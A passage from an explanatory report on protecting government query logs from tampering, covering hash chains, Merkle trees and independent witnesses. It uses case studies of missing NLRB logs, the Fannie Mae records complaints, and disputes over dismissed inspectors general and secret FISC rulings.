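Insider threat programmes are also poorly placed to investigate the people in charge. An agency's head appoints the official who runs its programme, approves its policy and chooses who reviews its compliance. The national policy's definition of "employee" excludes the president and vice president. A leader could turn the monitoring against staff who report misuse, because a search for leakers can easily identify someone collecting evidence for an inspector general. The NITTF guide tells programmes to protect whistleblowers and reports that many agencies warn staff not to use investigations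 for political purposes, but each programme still answers to its agency's head.

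## How can logs be protected from the people they record?

The best protection is to send a copy of each entry, as soon as the system writes it, to someone whom the people in the log don't control. Cryptography can then expose almost any later change, even one made by an administrator with full power over the original. But it can't recover an entry that the system never wrote. A dispute over missing records at a US labor agency shows how little anyone may be able to establish afterwards.

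### What can go wrong with a log

A query audit assumes that the log is complete and accurate. That assumption can fail in five ways:

| What happens | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Someone changes an entry | A normal entry with the wrong name, time or search term |
| Someone deletes an entry | A log with one entry fewer, and perhaps no visible gap |
| Someone cuts off the end | A log that stops early, as if nobody had searched since |
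| Someone shows different versions to different reviewers | A log that looks complete to each of them |
| The system never writes the entry | Nothing |

Accidents such as a full disk or a botched software update can also stop a system from recording, and the gap may look just like a cover-up. A reviewer therefore needs to know that records are missing, and roughly when they went missing, so that someone can ask why.

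### Separate custody and write-once storage

The simplest defence is to send a copy of every log entry to a custodian in another office or, preferably, another organisation. An administrator of the search system can still alter the original, but comparing it with the custodian's copy will reveal the change. The custodian's system should let the sender add entries but not edit them.

Logs are cheap to store. At an illustrative one kilobyte per entry, a year of queries at West Midlands Police would take up about 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick. Finding an independent custodian is harder. If two offices report to the same chief information officer, that officer can instruct both.

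Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions, usually until a set date. But Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that its security depends on the device working correctly. A reviewer has to trust the manufacturer and whoever set the device up. The device will also preserve an entry that someone altered before it arrived.

Copies can also stop arriving. To catch this, the search system can number its entries and send the custodian a short signal every minute, even when nobody is searching. If entry 4,119 arrives right after entry 4,117, entry 4,118 is missing. If the signals stop at 2:14 a.m., the custodian can ask what happened then.

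### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the data, or to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

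hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

If someone changes entry 3, hash 3 and every hash after it no longer match. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

An administrator who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating every hash after the change, which a computer can do quickly. The chain is useful only if someone else has kept a recent hash. If a regulator receives the latest hash at midnight, an administrator who rewrites the previous day's entries in the morning will have a chain that doesn't match the regulator's hash.

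The regulator's hash protects only the entries made before it. If West Midlands sent one hash a day, someone could alter up to about 23,000 recent queries without causing a mismatch. Sending one an hour would reduce that to fewer than 1,000. An outside copy is also the only way to detect that entries have been deleted from the end of the log, because the first 90 entries of a 100-entry chain still form a valid chain.

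### Keys that change with every entry

In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect old log entries on a machine that an intruder might later take over. The machine and a trusted custodian start with the same secret key. For each entry, the machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code, a short string that nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old key.

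Someone who takes over the machine at three o'clock will find the three o'clock key. The intruder can't use it to work out the two o'clock key or forge entries from that time, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The custodian still has the first key and can use it to recalculate all the later ones and check every code.

Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. As Crosby and Wallach describe it, entries made before the system is compromised remain tamper-evident, even if nobody knows when the compromise happened. It doesn't protect later entries, because the intruder has the current key and can write anything.

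This makes the method better against hackers than against insiders. An administrator who set up the machine may have kept a copy of the first key, and could then forge the whole log. The custodian could also forge it, so reviewers have to trust the custodian. If an intruder deletes everything since noon and stops the logging, the remaining codes will still be correct, so the custodian will notice only if they expected more entries.

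### Merkle trees

To confirm that an early entry belongs to a hash chain of a billion entries, a reviewer would have to recalculate nearly every link after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster by arranging the hashes in pairs.

The log operator first hashes every entry, then hashes each pair of hashes together, and repeats this until only one is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls this last one the tree head hash, and explains that changing any record changes the hashes at every level above it. A log with eight entries has this tree:

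| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Tree head | H(1–8) |
| Groups of four | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Pairs | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Single entries | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

Suppose that an inspector general has a copy of the tree head and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and three hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). The inspector general then takes four steps:

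1. Hash entry 3 to get H(3).
2. Hash H(3) together with H(4) to get H(3–4).
3. Hash H(1–2) together with H(3–4) to get H(1–4).
4. Hash H(1–4) together with H(5–8), and compare the result with the tree head.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log, in exactly this form, when the operator produced the tree head. The inspector general doesn't need to see the other seven entries. But a reviewer could use H(4) to test guesses about entry 4, so the operator should mix a random number into each entry before hashing it.

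Every time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof needs one more hash. A proof for eight entries needs three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Thirty doublings give 1,073,741,824, so a proof for a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. A common hash function produces 32-byte hashes, so the whole proof takes up 960 bytes, about as much as a short email.

A similar proof can show that a log has only grown. Suppose the inspector general kept the tree head H(1–4) from when the log had four entries, and now receives a new tree head for eight. The operator supplies H(5–8). If hashing the old tree head together with H(5–8) gives the new tree head, the first four hashes are unchanged and in the same order. An operator who had cut off or replaced entry 4 could not pass this test.

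Crosby and Wallach designed their version for an untrusted operator. Auditors repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. In tests, their system handled more than 1,750 new entries a second. At that speed it could log a month of West Midlands queries in under seven minutes, so police forces can't reasonably call the method too slow.

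However, an operator could delete the text of an entry and keep its hash. The tree would look intact until someone requested that entry. If ten of 700,000 entries were missing their text, an auditor who requested a random 3 percent would have only a 26 percent chance of finding any of them. An auditor who downloaded the whole log would find all ten. Google similarly distinguishes checks that any user can run from audits of the entire dataset, which it expects only a few dedicated auditors to carry out.

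Agencies often have to erase old personal data. A log can keep only the hashes of expired entries and still show that those entries existed. Auditors could then distinguish an entry that reached its deletion date from one written last week whose text is missing.

### Independent witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs, a true one for internal auditors and a cleaned-up one for an outside watchdog. Each would produce valid proofs for its own tree head. The auditors and the watchdog would discover the second log only by comparing tree heads, so it is better to have independent witnesses compare them routinely. A witness receives each new tree head, checks that it extends the previous one, and signs it. Reviewers then reject any tree head without enough signatures.

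If three of four witnesses must sign a log, any two groups of three share at least two members, so the operator could get two conflicting logs signed only if at least two witnesses were willing to sign both. With a single witness, the operator would need to corrupt only that one.

For a police database, the witnesses might be a data protection regulator, a court and two other police forces. They would see a string of characters and the number of entries, but no names or search terms, so they would not need permission to read police records. An intelligence agency might consider even the number of entries sensitive.

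The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. Browsers use digital certificates to check that a site is genuine, but a company that issues them can be tricked into giving one to an impostor. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers such as Chrome look for evidence of logging before accepting a certificate, and anyone can scan the logs for certificates that should not have been issued.

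A police database could use the same idea by withholding every search result until the custodian has returned a signed receipt for the log entry. Every answer an officer got through the normal software would then leave a record. But searches would stop whenever the custodian's system failed, so the force would need a backup custodian. Administrators with direct access to the underlying files could still read them without a receipt.

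Another advantage of certificate logs is that website owners can read them freely and have a strong reason to look for false certificates. Only a handful of people are authorised to read a police log, and they may be busy.

### What none of this solves

None of these methods can protect an entry the system never made. The FBI's search logs omitted every use of the filter tool, and a Merkle tree would have preserved the logs with those entries still missing.

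One partial remedy is to compare the log with a second record from a different source. If a database's own counter shows that 23,412 answers were released yesterday and the log has 23,409 entries, three are missing. This works best if different people run the two systems, and it fails if neither system counts uses of the function in question.

A tamper-evident log also preserves false or useless reasons, such as the "la la la la" entries in Norfolk, but the officer can't replace them later without being noticed.

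Finally, someone has to check the logs and the proofs. Nobody needed to tamper with the log in Shively because nobody was reading it, and proofs can go unread too. If the witnesses' software reports a mismatch but nobody has the job of investigating it, the operator has little to fear.

### The missing records at the US labor board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is a small federal agency that handles disputes between American employers and workers. Its case files contain companies' business secrets and confidential information about people who want to form unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's computer systems, told Congress that he suspected a serious data breach linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

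Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) includes Berulis's sworn declaration, in which he says that an assistant chief information officer told him by phone on 3 March about an instruction to make no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE staff. His account of the instruction is second-hand, and it is narrower than the one in MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), which says that DOGE's team asked the agency not to log its activities. An agency could log what an account did without recording the account's creation, although it would then be harder to tell who was using the account.

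According to Berulis, DOGE was to receive "tenant owner" accounts, which had more power than the chief information officer's. He says these accounts can restrict who sees the logs, send the logs elsewhere and, in some applications, delete them. His own high-level access normally required approval and a stated reason each time, and the highest level he could request lasted at most an hour. If he is right, the agency gave control of the logs to the people whose actions it should have been recording.

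Berulis says that over the next few days he found a large section of records missing and a network monitoring tool switched off. He and his colleagues could not get logs for the period, but he found that about 10 gigabytes of data appeared to have left the case management system, followed by a similar spike in traffic out of the agency's network. The agency's cloud computing bill also rose by 8 percent without any new resources to explain it. These traces suggest something unusual happened, but they don't show who did it or which files left the system.

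The NLRB's acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, denied that DOGE had requested or received access to the agency's systems, and said an internal investigation had found no breach. DOGE did not respond to NPR, which first reported the story. Berulis acknowledges that the missing logs make it impossible to prove what data was taken. Russ Handorf, a former FBI cybersecurity specialist who reviewed the technical evidence for NPR, found it alarming but said only an investigation could establish who was responsible.

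Some of the gaps may be innocent, because the agency's logging was generally poor. Berulis wrote that the agency lacked mature tools for detecting insider threats and had too many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody audited. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found that the agency had missed two 2023 deadlines for better event logging and had postponed its annual review of privileged accounts. The auditors still rated its security programme "effective" overall.

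The dispute would probably be narrower if another agency had been receiving copies of the logs. That agency would now have either the entries from early March or a record of the minute they stopped, and investigators could have asked who was on the system at that time. Even if the copies didn't show who owned an unrecorded account, they could have shown when someone used it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, later examined a different period. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two employees of another agency had agreements to work at the NLRB as its DOGE team. They requested access to seven human resources systems, and the NLRB created accounts that covered two of those systems. But the employees never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins in the logs of their main network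 accounts.

That is good evidence that the two did not use those accounts. It neither confirms nor refutes what Berulis said about March, because GAO left the period before 16 April to the NLRB's inspector general. But NLRB officials contradicted his account of a visit in early March, telling GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day after his disclosure.

GAO also reported that the NLRB had deleted the team's accounts on the individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to observe those systems, so GAO could not verify how much access the agency had given the team. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) quotes a WIRED article that interprets this as the deletion of records showing what DOGE staff had accessed and when. GAO itself reported the deletion of accounts, not logs, and said that the main network accounts were an exception.

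Closing the accounts of people who have left is normal security practice, but the NLRB could have saved a record of each account's permissions first. It knew by then that Congress and its own inspector general were interested in DOGE's access. An audit log is much harder to interpret if nobody knows what its users were able to do.

The inspector general's investigation became public in May 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025). In July 2026, WIRED described it as still under way. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five open investigations at the end of March but gives no findings on the DOGE allegations.

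The office is small, with an inspector general, six other staff positions and contract auditors. In December 2025 the NLRB accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's budget, about a quarter of the $2.3 million the office had requested for fiscal year 2027. The inspector general objected that the office could not maintain sufficient oversight without the requested money, though the same report says the agency did not try to use the budget to interfere with the office's independence. The agency had not yet carried out the recommendations to improve event logging and review privileged accounts.

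According to Law360's *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records*, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee has since urged the NLRB and other agencies to preserve their records for the next Congress, and warned that officials who unlawfully destroy documents could face criminal penalties. The warning may deter some officials, but the agencies still hold the records, and it can't restore any logs that were already missing in March 2025.

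## What happens when the person whose searches need review is in charge?

A query audit is weakest against the person in charge. A leader can have a subordinate run a search so that the log records the subordinate's name. If a reviewer asks about it, the leader can dismiss the reviewer, cut their budget or withhold records. Journalists have reported much of this happening at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, although nobody has publicly established that the searches there were improper. Two older disputes, over White House requests for FBI files and over Americans' names in intelligence reports, show that reviewing such requests depends heavily on whether another agency has kept a record.

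### How an order drops out of the log

Suppose the head of an agency wants to see a political rival's file. He tells his deputy, the deputy asks a manager, and the manager asks an analyst to look it up. The log will show the analyst's name. If it also has a requester field, like the one at West Midlands Police, the analyst will probably enter the manager's name, because only the manager spoke to her. An auditor who follows up will be told at each step that the order came from above, and will eventually have to question the agency head, who can end the audit.

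The analyst may not know that anything is wrong, because agency heads often have good reasons to ask for a particular file. An analyst who demands an explanation also risks her job. An agency could require staff to record who first ordered a search and attach the message containing the order, which would protect both the staff and the person they looked up. But a leader could still get around that rule by giving the order aloud to a loyal aide. Political appointees can also still request the FBI's most sensitive queries, although Congress barred them from approving those queries.

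### The complaints at Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, so they hold financial details about millions of borrowers. Bill Pulte has directed their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), since March 2025, and President Trump also put him in temporary charge of the intelligence director's office in 2026. According to Taylor and Prentice (2026), in *Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*, Pulte appointed himself chairman of both of the companies he regulates.

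In 2025 Pulte publicly accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. They included Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, Senator Adam Schiff and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. All three deny wrongdoing. Pulte has defended the referrals as an effort to root out fraud.

According to Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, the FHFA's inspector general normally investigates such suspicions and decides whether to refer them. Garcia is a political opponent of Pulte, but Reuters also reported that Pulte had bypassed the inspector general. An inspector general handling the cases would have had an obvious reason to ask where the mortgage records came from.

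The claim that someone misused the records rests mainly on a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, which cited unnamed people. They said Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations group had received internal complaints that senior officials improperly told staff to open the mortgage documents of James and others. According to *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Bill Pulte's mortgage fraud hunt* (Walter-Warner, 2025), the investigators wanted to know who had given the orders, whether Pulte had the authority to obtain the documents and whether officials had followed the proper procedure. A log that listed only the employees who opened the files could not have shown who gave the orders or whether Pulte had that authority. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had already written to Pulte that it was unclear who had ordered the records and on what basis.

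In September 2026 the Journal reported that Pulte had also examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, then the second most senior official at the Justice Department, who was clashing with him over the investigations. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) reports that some officials believed Pulte wanted information he could use to put pressure on Blanche. That belief is weaker evidence than the complaints, because it is unnamed officials' view of someone else's motive.

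Pulte denies improperly pulling any internal files, according to *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026). He had earlier attributed his allegations to tips and public records. An FHFA spokesperson responded to the Journal's first report by accusing its sources of "completely fabricating false and defamatory claims". Nobody has published a finding on the complaints. FHFA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 reported no substantiated misconduct by senior government employees, but it would not have included an unfinished inquiry.

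Fannie Mae's access logs could help settle this. If they showed that nobody opened James's file before Pulte referred her, they would strongly support his account. If staff opened it first, with no tip or case number on record, he would have more to explain. The published accounts don't describe any such logs.

### What happened to the investigators

About a dozen officials in Fannie Mae's ethics and internal investigations unit lost their jobs on 30 October 2025, according to Inman's *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie* (2025). They were among dozens of staff Pulte said he had fired at the company that week, and he gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the reason.

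By then the group had passed its inquiry into the James documents to the FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen. He gave the report to the federal prosecutors who had charged James, partly because it might help her defence, one person told the Journal. On 3 November Reuters reported that Allen was losing his post. In the story, carried by the Cyprus Mail (2025), four people said the White House had sent him notice after he tried to give the prosecutors important information. He was also planning to tell Congress that the FHFA was not cooperating with his office, according to Government Executive's *Housing regulator watchdog ousted* (2025).

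According to later reports, Pulte himself removed Allen. The dismissals are documented, but the idea that they were meant to stop the inquiry is an inference from their timing and from anonymous accounts.

The criminal case against James did not settle how anyone got her records either. A judge dismissed the charges because the prosecutor was not lawfully appointed, and two grand juries then declined to re-indict her.

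A separate episode at Fannie Mae is better documented. Emails seen by the Associated Press show that the company's head of marketing gave confidential pricing data to Freddie Mac in October 2025. A senior executive objected in an email with the subject line "As Per Director Pulte's Ask", and the company's top lawyer warned that nobody should ever share such data. The senior executive and the lawyer were both out of their jobs within weeks, as was the chief executive, according to Slodysko (2025), in *‘Very problematic’ disclosure of ‘confidential competitive’ data between Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac*.

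Pulte and the head of marketing did not respond to the Associated Press. The FHFA did not address the AP's questions, but said it requires the companies to obey the law. The data concerned business prices, not borrowers' personal files. Still, the subject line is evidence of whose request the staff thought they were carrying out, and an ordinary access log would not have recorded that.

### The watchdog's records and budget

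In October 2026 the inspector general's office told Congress that the FHFA had refused to give it records during at least three evaluations, and called the obstruction "unprecedented". Taylor and Prentice found no similar complaint in the office's reports going back at least a decade. The evaluations named so far concern lending on apartment buildings and Fannie Mae's loan reviews, so the refusals are not evidence that the FHFA hid records about the James complaints.

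The FHFA says it delivered every document the office had legal authority to request, and that it completed 56 document requests and attended 16 hour-long meetings for three recent reviews. Those numbers can't resolve the dispute, because an agency could answer 56 requests and refuse the most important one. *FHFA watchdog accuses Pulte of 'unprecedented' obstruction* (Kingsley and Baynes, 2026) reports that the office acknowledged it had since received enough information to continue, but said the delay had been significant.

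The FHFA also controls its inspector general's budget, which comes from fees the agency collects from the companies it regulates. The inspector general's office asked for $57.6 million for the 2027 fiscal year, and the FHFA gave it $20 million, a cut of more than 60 percent from the year before. The office expected to lose 70 to 80 percent of its staff and to end nearly all its criminal investigations, according to a letter from 11 Democratic senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

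The FHFA replied that the office had requested nearly nine times the average budget of a federal watchdog, and that independence doesn't exempt it from financial discipline. The principle is reasonable, but the agency under review is a poor choice to enforce it. The National Labor Relations Board's inspector general depends on the board for money in much the same way.

The office learned of the cut about two weeks after it seemed to have reached an understanding with the FHFA over its role. Critics call the cut retaliation, but the fiscal year was about to begin, so the timing also fits an ordinary budget decision. In late September, the office published an audit that found the FHFA's security controls did not effectively protect the agency's network against internal threats, according to the title on FHFA OIG's list of reports. An office left with a fifth of its staff will struggle to check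 whether the agency fixes those controls.

Pulte has less power to stop the GAO's inquiry than any of the others, because the GAO works for Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Pulte Faces Federal Watchdog’s Probe After His Fraud Accusations* (2025) reported that the GAO had accepted a request from eight Democratic senators. They asked it to examine whether the FHFA had changed its standards for fraud investigations and whether staff were following the agency's controls. They also asked about the rules for disclosing people's financial records, according to RISMedia. The GAO may finish in late 2026 or early 2027, more than a year after the dismissals, and by then some of the people who could explain the records will have left.

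### The White House requests for FBI files

In 1993 and 1994 a White House security office asked the FBI for background files on several hundred people, many of them officials from earlier Republican administrations who no longer worked there. These files can contain unproven rumours, details of personal finances, and interviews with neighbours and former colleagues. The FBI sent them because it routinely supplied files on people who needed access to the White House.

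The requests came to light in June 1996, during a House committee's investigation into why the White House had fired its travel office staff. The committee obtained a request for the file of Billy Dale, the office's former head, made seven months after he lost his job. The form listed "access" as the reason, although Dale no longer needed access. It also carried the typed name of the White House counsel, Bernard Nussbaum, who said he had known nothing about the request.

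In this case, the record attributed the request to someone senior, though a junior employee had apparently made it. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, said that the system had relied on good faith and that the White House's requests had "victimized" the bureau. Craig Livingstone, the head of the security office, resigned. He and Anthony Marceca, the colleague who had ordered the files, blamed an outdated list of people with White House passes.

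Many Republicans suspected the White House of looking for damaging information about political opponents. Robert Ray, an independent counsel, reported in 2000 that he had found no substantial and credible evidence that senior White House officials were involved in seeking the files, and he brought no charges. Even so, the system had let a small office collect hundreds of sensitive files by filling in forms. The FBI could have stopped most of the requests by asking whether each person still worked at the White House.

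The FBI had its own record of what it had sent, so investigators did not have to rely on the White House to count the files. They were also unusually well protected, because a panel of judges chose the independent counsel and the attorney general could dismiss him only for good cause. Congress let the law that provided these protections expire in 1999. Attorneys general now appoint special counsels under the Justice Department's own rules, so a president's choice of attorney general matters much more.

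### When the log clears the officials

Intelligence reports usually hide Americans' names behind labels such as "U.S. Person 1". An official who needs a name to understand a report can ask the agency that wrote it to reveal, or "unmask", the name. The NSA logs who asked, for which report and why, and decides whether to approve the request. The NSA unmasked 9,529 identities in 2017 and 16,721 in 2018, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so a request is not in itself a sign of misconduct.

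Some Republicans accused officials in the Obama administration of using these requests to spy on Trump's circle. In May 2020 Richard Grenell, then acting director of national intelligence, declassified a list of officials whose names were on requests that had revealed the identity of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser. The requests were made between Trump's election and the end of January 2017. The list included Joe Biden, who was vice president during most of that period and was running against Trump by 2020.

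The list was weaker evidence of misuse than it appeared. In its covering memo, the NSA said that everyone on the list was authorised to see the original reports and that the requests had passed the normal review. It also said it could not confirm whether those officials had seen Flynn's name. Staff and intelligence briefers often make requests for the officials they serve. Samantha Power, the former ambassador to the United Nations, told House investigators that she had not made many of the requests logged under her name.

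Attorney General William Barr asked John Bash, a federal prosecutor, to review the unmasking requests. Bash found no evidence that senior officials had made them for political or other improper reasons. The Justice Department ended the review in 2020 without charges or a public report, and BuzzFeed News published Bash's findings in 2022. The findings are more convincing because he and Barr both served the president who had promoted the accusation.

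Bash could test the accusation only because the NSA had recorded the requests and the reasons for them. But the log was no help in finding out how news of Flynn's calls with the Russian ambassador had leaked, because the FBI had never masked his name in its own account of the calls. The episode also shows that a leader can use a log against rivals by releasing the requesters' names without their reasons.

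The Nussbaum form and Power's requests both suggest a simple improvement. Whenever someone makes a request in a superior's name, the system could notify the superior and ask for confirmation, much as West Midlands Police emailed officers about searches that colleagues had run for them. A leader who had not asked for the request would find out quickly, and one who had could not easily deny it later.

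### When a president dismisses the reviewers

President Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025, which Senators Grassley and Durbin questioned at the time, led eight of them to sue. Their case tested how well the law protects such reviewers. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that Trump had broken the law by firing them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons. But she did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given proper notice and fired them again a month later.

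The notice rule therefore delays a dismissal but does not prevent it. During the thirty days, an inspector general could still brief Congress, pass evidence to prosecutors and make sure that copies of the logs are somewhere safe. A president who ignores the rule takes away that time, and the ruling suggests that the inspector general may not get the job back.

Government Executive reported that by November 2025 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and replaced at least five acting ones. Allen was one of the acting inspectors general he replaced. A letter published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2025) objected that Congress had received neither notice nor an explanation before Allen's removal. A year later nobody had named a permanent replacement, and the office's temporary head was warning Congress about obstruction and budget cuts.

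Members of independent boards may also be losing their protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose staff later reported on the FBI's searches. After a Supreme Court ruling on agency heads, a federal appeals court was considering in November 2026 whether the administration could remove members of two other small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). If presidents can dismiss such members at will, Congress will find it hard to create a reviewer whose job is secure anywhere inside the executive branch.

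### Which reviewer can question a leader?

The table compares five kinds of reviewer, using American examples for the first four and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner for the last.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who holds the log | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The organisation's managers | The same managers | The organisation | Managers, and sometimes the board |
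| Inspector general | The president with the Senate's consent, or the agency head | The president or the agency head, after notice to Congress | The agency, though the inspector general has a legal right to see it | The agency head and Congress |
| Court, such as the FISC | The chief justice, from judges who already hold office for life | Congress can impeach a judge; the president can't dismiss one | The agency, which gives the court reports or extracts | The government and, for important FISC rulings, Congress; the public may see an edited version |
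| Legislature | Voters elect members; party leaders largely choose committees | Voters, and party leaders for committee seats | The agency, unless the committee obtains a copy | Other legislators, and the public if the findings are not secret |
| Independent commissioner | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and ministers | Both houses of Parliament must agree, with narrow exceptions such as a prison sentence | The agencies, which must give access | The prime minister, who gives Parliament a version that may leave out secrets |

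Internal auditors can't safely investigate their own chief. Fannie Mae's ethics staff could take complaints about senior officials and pass them on, but the staff later lost their jobs. An inspector general also reports to Congress, which makes findings harder to suppress, but can still be dismissed and, at some agencies, lose funding.

Judges are much safer from the people they review, but they normally see only what someone brings to them. Representative Eric Swalwell, another Democrat whom Pulte referred for prosecution, tried to put the question before a judge by suing under the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies disclose personal information. But most people whose records an official has opened don't know enough to sue.

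A legislature can investigate almost anything, but its interest depends on who controls it. While Democrats were in the minority, they asked the FHFA for information about Pulte's investigations, and the agency did not respond, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Following Warren and Senate Democrats' Urging, Independent Watchdog Launches Investigation*. *Democrats demand testimony from housing director* (Mueller, 2026) reported that they were still calling for Pulte to appear before Congress in October 2026. They will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January 2027. Legislators from a leader's own party would probably be less eager to investigate him, and his opponents may do so for the wrong reasons.

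The commissioner has strong protection from dismissal and a standing duty to inspect, and so doesn't need a lawsuit or an election to begin work. But the prime minister appoints the commissioner and decides what to leave out of the published report.

In all five cases the agency normally holds the log, so even a reviewer whom the leader can't dismiss may have to wait for the leader's staff to hand it over. The FHFA dispute shows how long it can take to enforce a legal right to "all records". If an outside custodian already held a copy, the evidence would still be there for the next reviewer after the leader dismissed one.

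## How can secret queries be audited without giving away the secrets?

Governments mostly let a few outsiders with security clearances read the records, then publish edited findings and statistics. This protects most of the secrets, but the outsiders rely heavily on what the agency tells them, and the government usually decides what the public may read. In late November 2026 the US government was still withholding a court ruling on its searches, more than two months after the legal deadline for publishing it. Cryptography could let anyone check that an agency had followed certain rules without seeing whom it searched for, but it can't verify that the agency's entries are true.

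### Why a query log is worth stealing

A log of intelligence queries is a list of what a state wants to know. A foreign spy service that read the FBI's log could find out which of its agents the bureau suspected and pull them out. The names missing from the log would be almost as useful, because the service could leave those agents in place.

The danger is real. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said hackers backed by China had broken into American telecommunications companies and copied information that law enforcement had sought under court orders.

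Sending every log entry to an outside custodian adds a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service could get the second copy by breaking into the custodian's building or recruiting its staff. An intelligence agency can therefore reasonably insist that the custodian be as secure as the agency itself.

But secrecy also protects people who misuse the system. The rules that hide a search for a spy also hide a search for a politician's donors. Officials whom a log would embarrass may also help decide who can see it.

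### Letting a few outsiders into the room

Inspectors with security clearances can read a whole log, as Justice Department lawyers do with the FBI's searches of Americans' messages. They can't publicly describe most of what they find, so citizens have to trust their conclusions. A closed court such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can order changes, but it usually hears only the government's side.

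In 2024 Congress gave certain members and designated staff the right to attend any FISC proceeding. The Justice Department then wrote rules that greatly limited this access. Observers could not take notes, and could discuss what they heard only with other designated observers. No more than four could attend at once, members could not attend alongside their own designated staff, and the department could send observers out of any part of a hearing.

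Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the Justice Department to change its rules for congressional attendance at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They argued that protecting secrets did not justify keeping observers out, since only members of Congress and fully cleared staff could attend anyway. The department argues the government's case in that court, so it was setting the terms for the people who were supposed to watch it. It later agreed to revise the rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls for Clean FISA Extension after Securing Key Transparency Reforms*.

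### The ruling that Americans can't read

On 17 March 2026 the FISC issued a secret ruling that criticised the tools agencies use to filter Section 702 data. The Justice Department delivered the classified text to Congress in April. According to The American Prospect, the public learned of the criticism on 9 April from The New York Times, which had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to lawmakers. The first public account therefore drew on the administration's own summary of a ruling that criticised its agencies' tools.

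Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, could say little more in *FISA*, a Senate speech on 16 April (Wyden, 2026). He said the court had found "major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights, but did not describe them. He also said several administrations had relied on a separate secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. The director of national intelligence had refused to publish it, so Wyden wrote a classified explanation and left it in a secure room for other senators.

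On 3 June, Wyden (2026) likewise urged senators and their cleared staff to read his classified letter about the court's findings before they voted on Section 702. Senators could therefore consider the details when voting, but could not share them with voters.

Wyden also tried to get the ruling itself released. On 30 April he proposed that a 45-day extension of Section 702 require its publication. In a speech reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), he said that the law already required the government to declassify the ruling and that his bill would only make it do so before the vote. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, objected. As a concession, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to write to the administration, according to The Intercept (2026). Their letter said they expected publication within 15 days (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden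 Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*).

The letter wasn't binding, and the administration let the date pass. In June Wyden proposed a five-week extension with some transparency measures, but he says Cotton blocked that too. Section 702 then expired. The Senate has a stronger power. Under rules it adopted in 1976, the Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose classified information. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide the matter, but disclosure then requires a majority willing to overrule the president.

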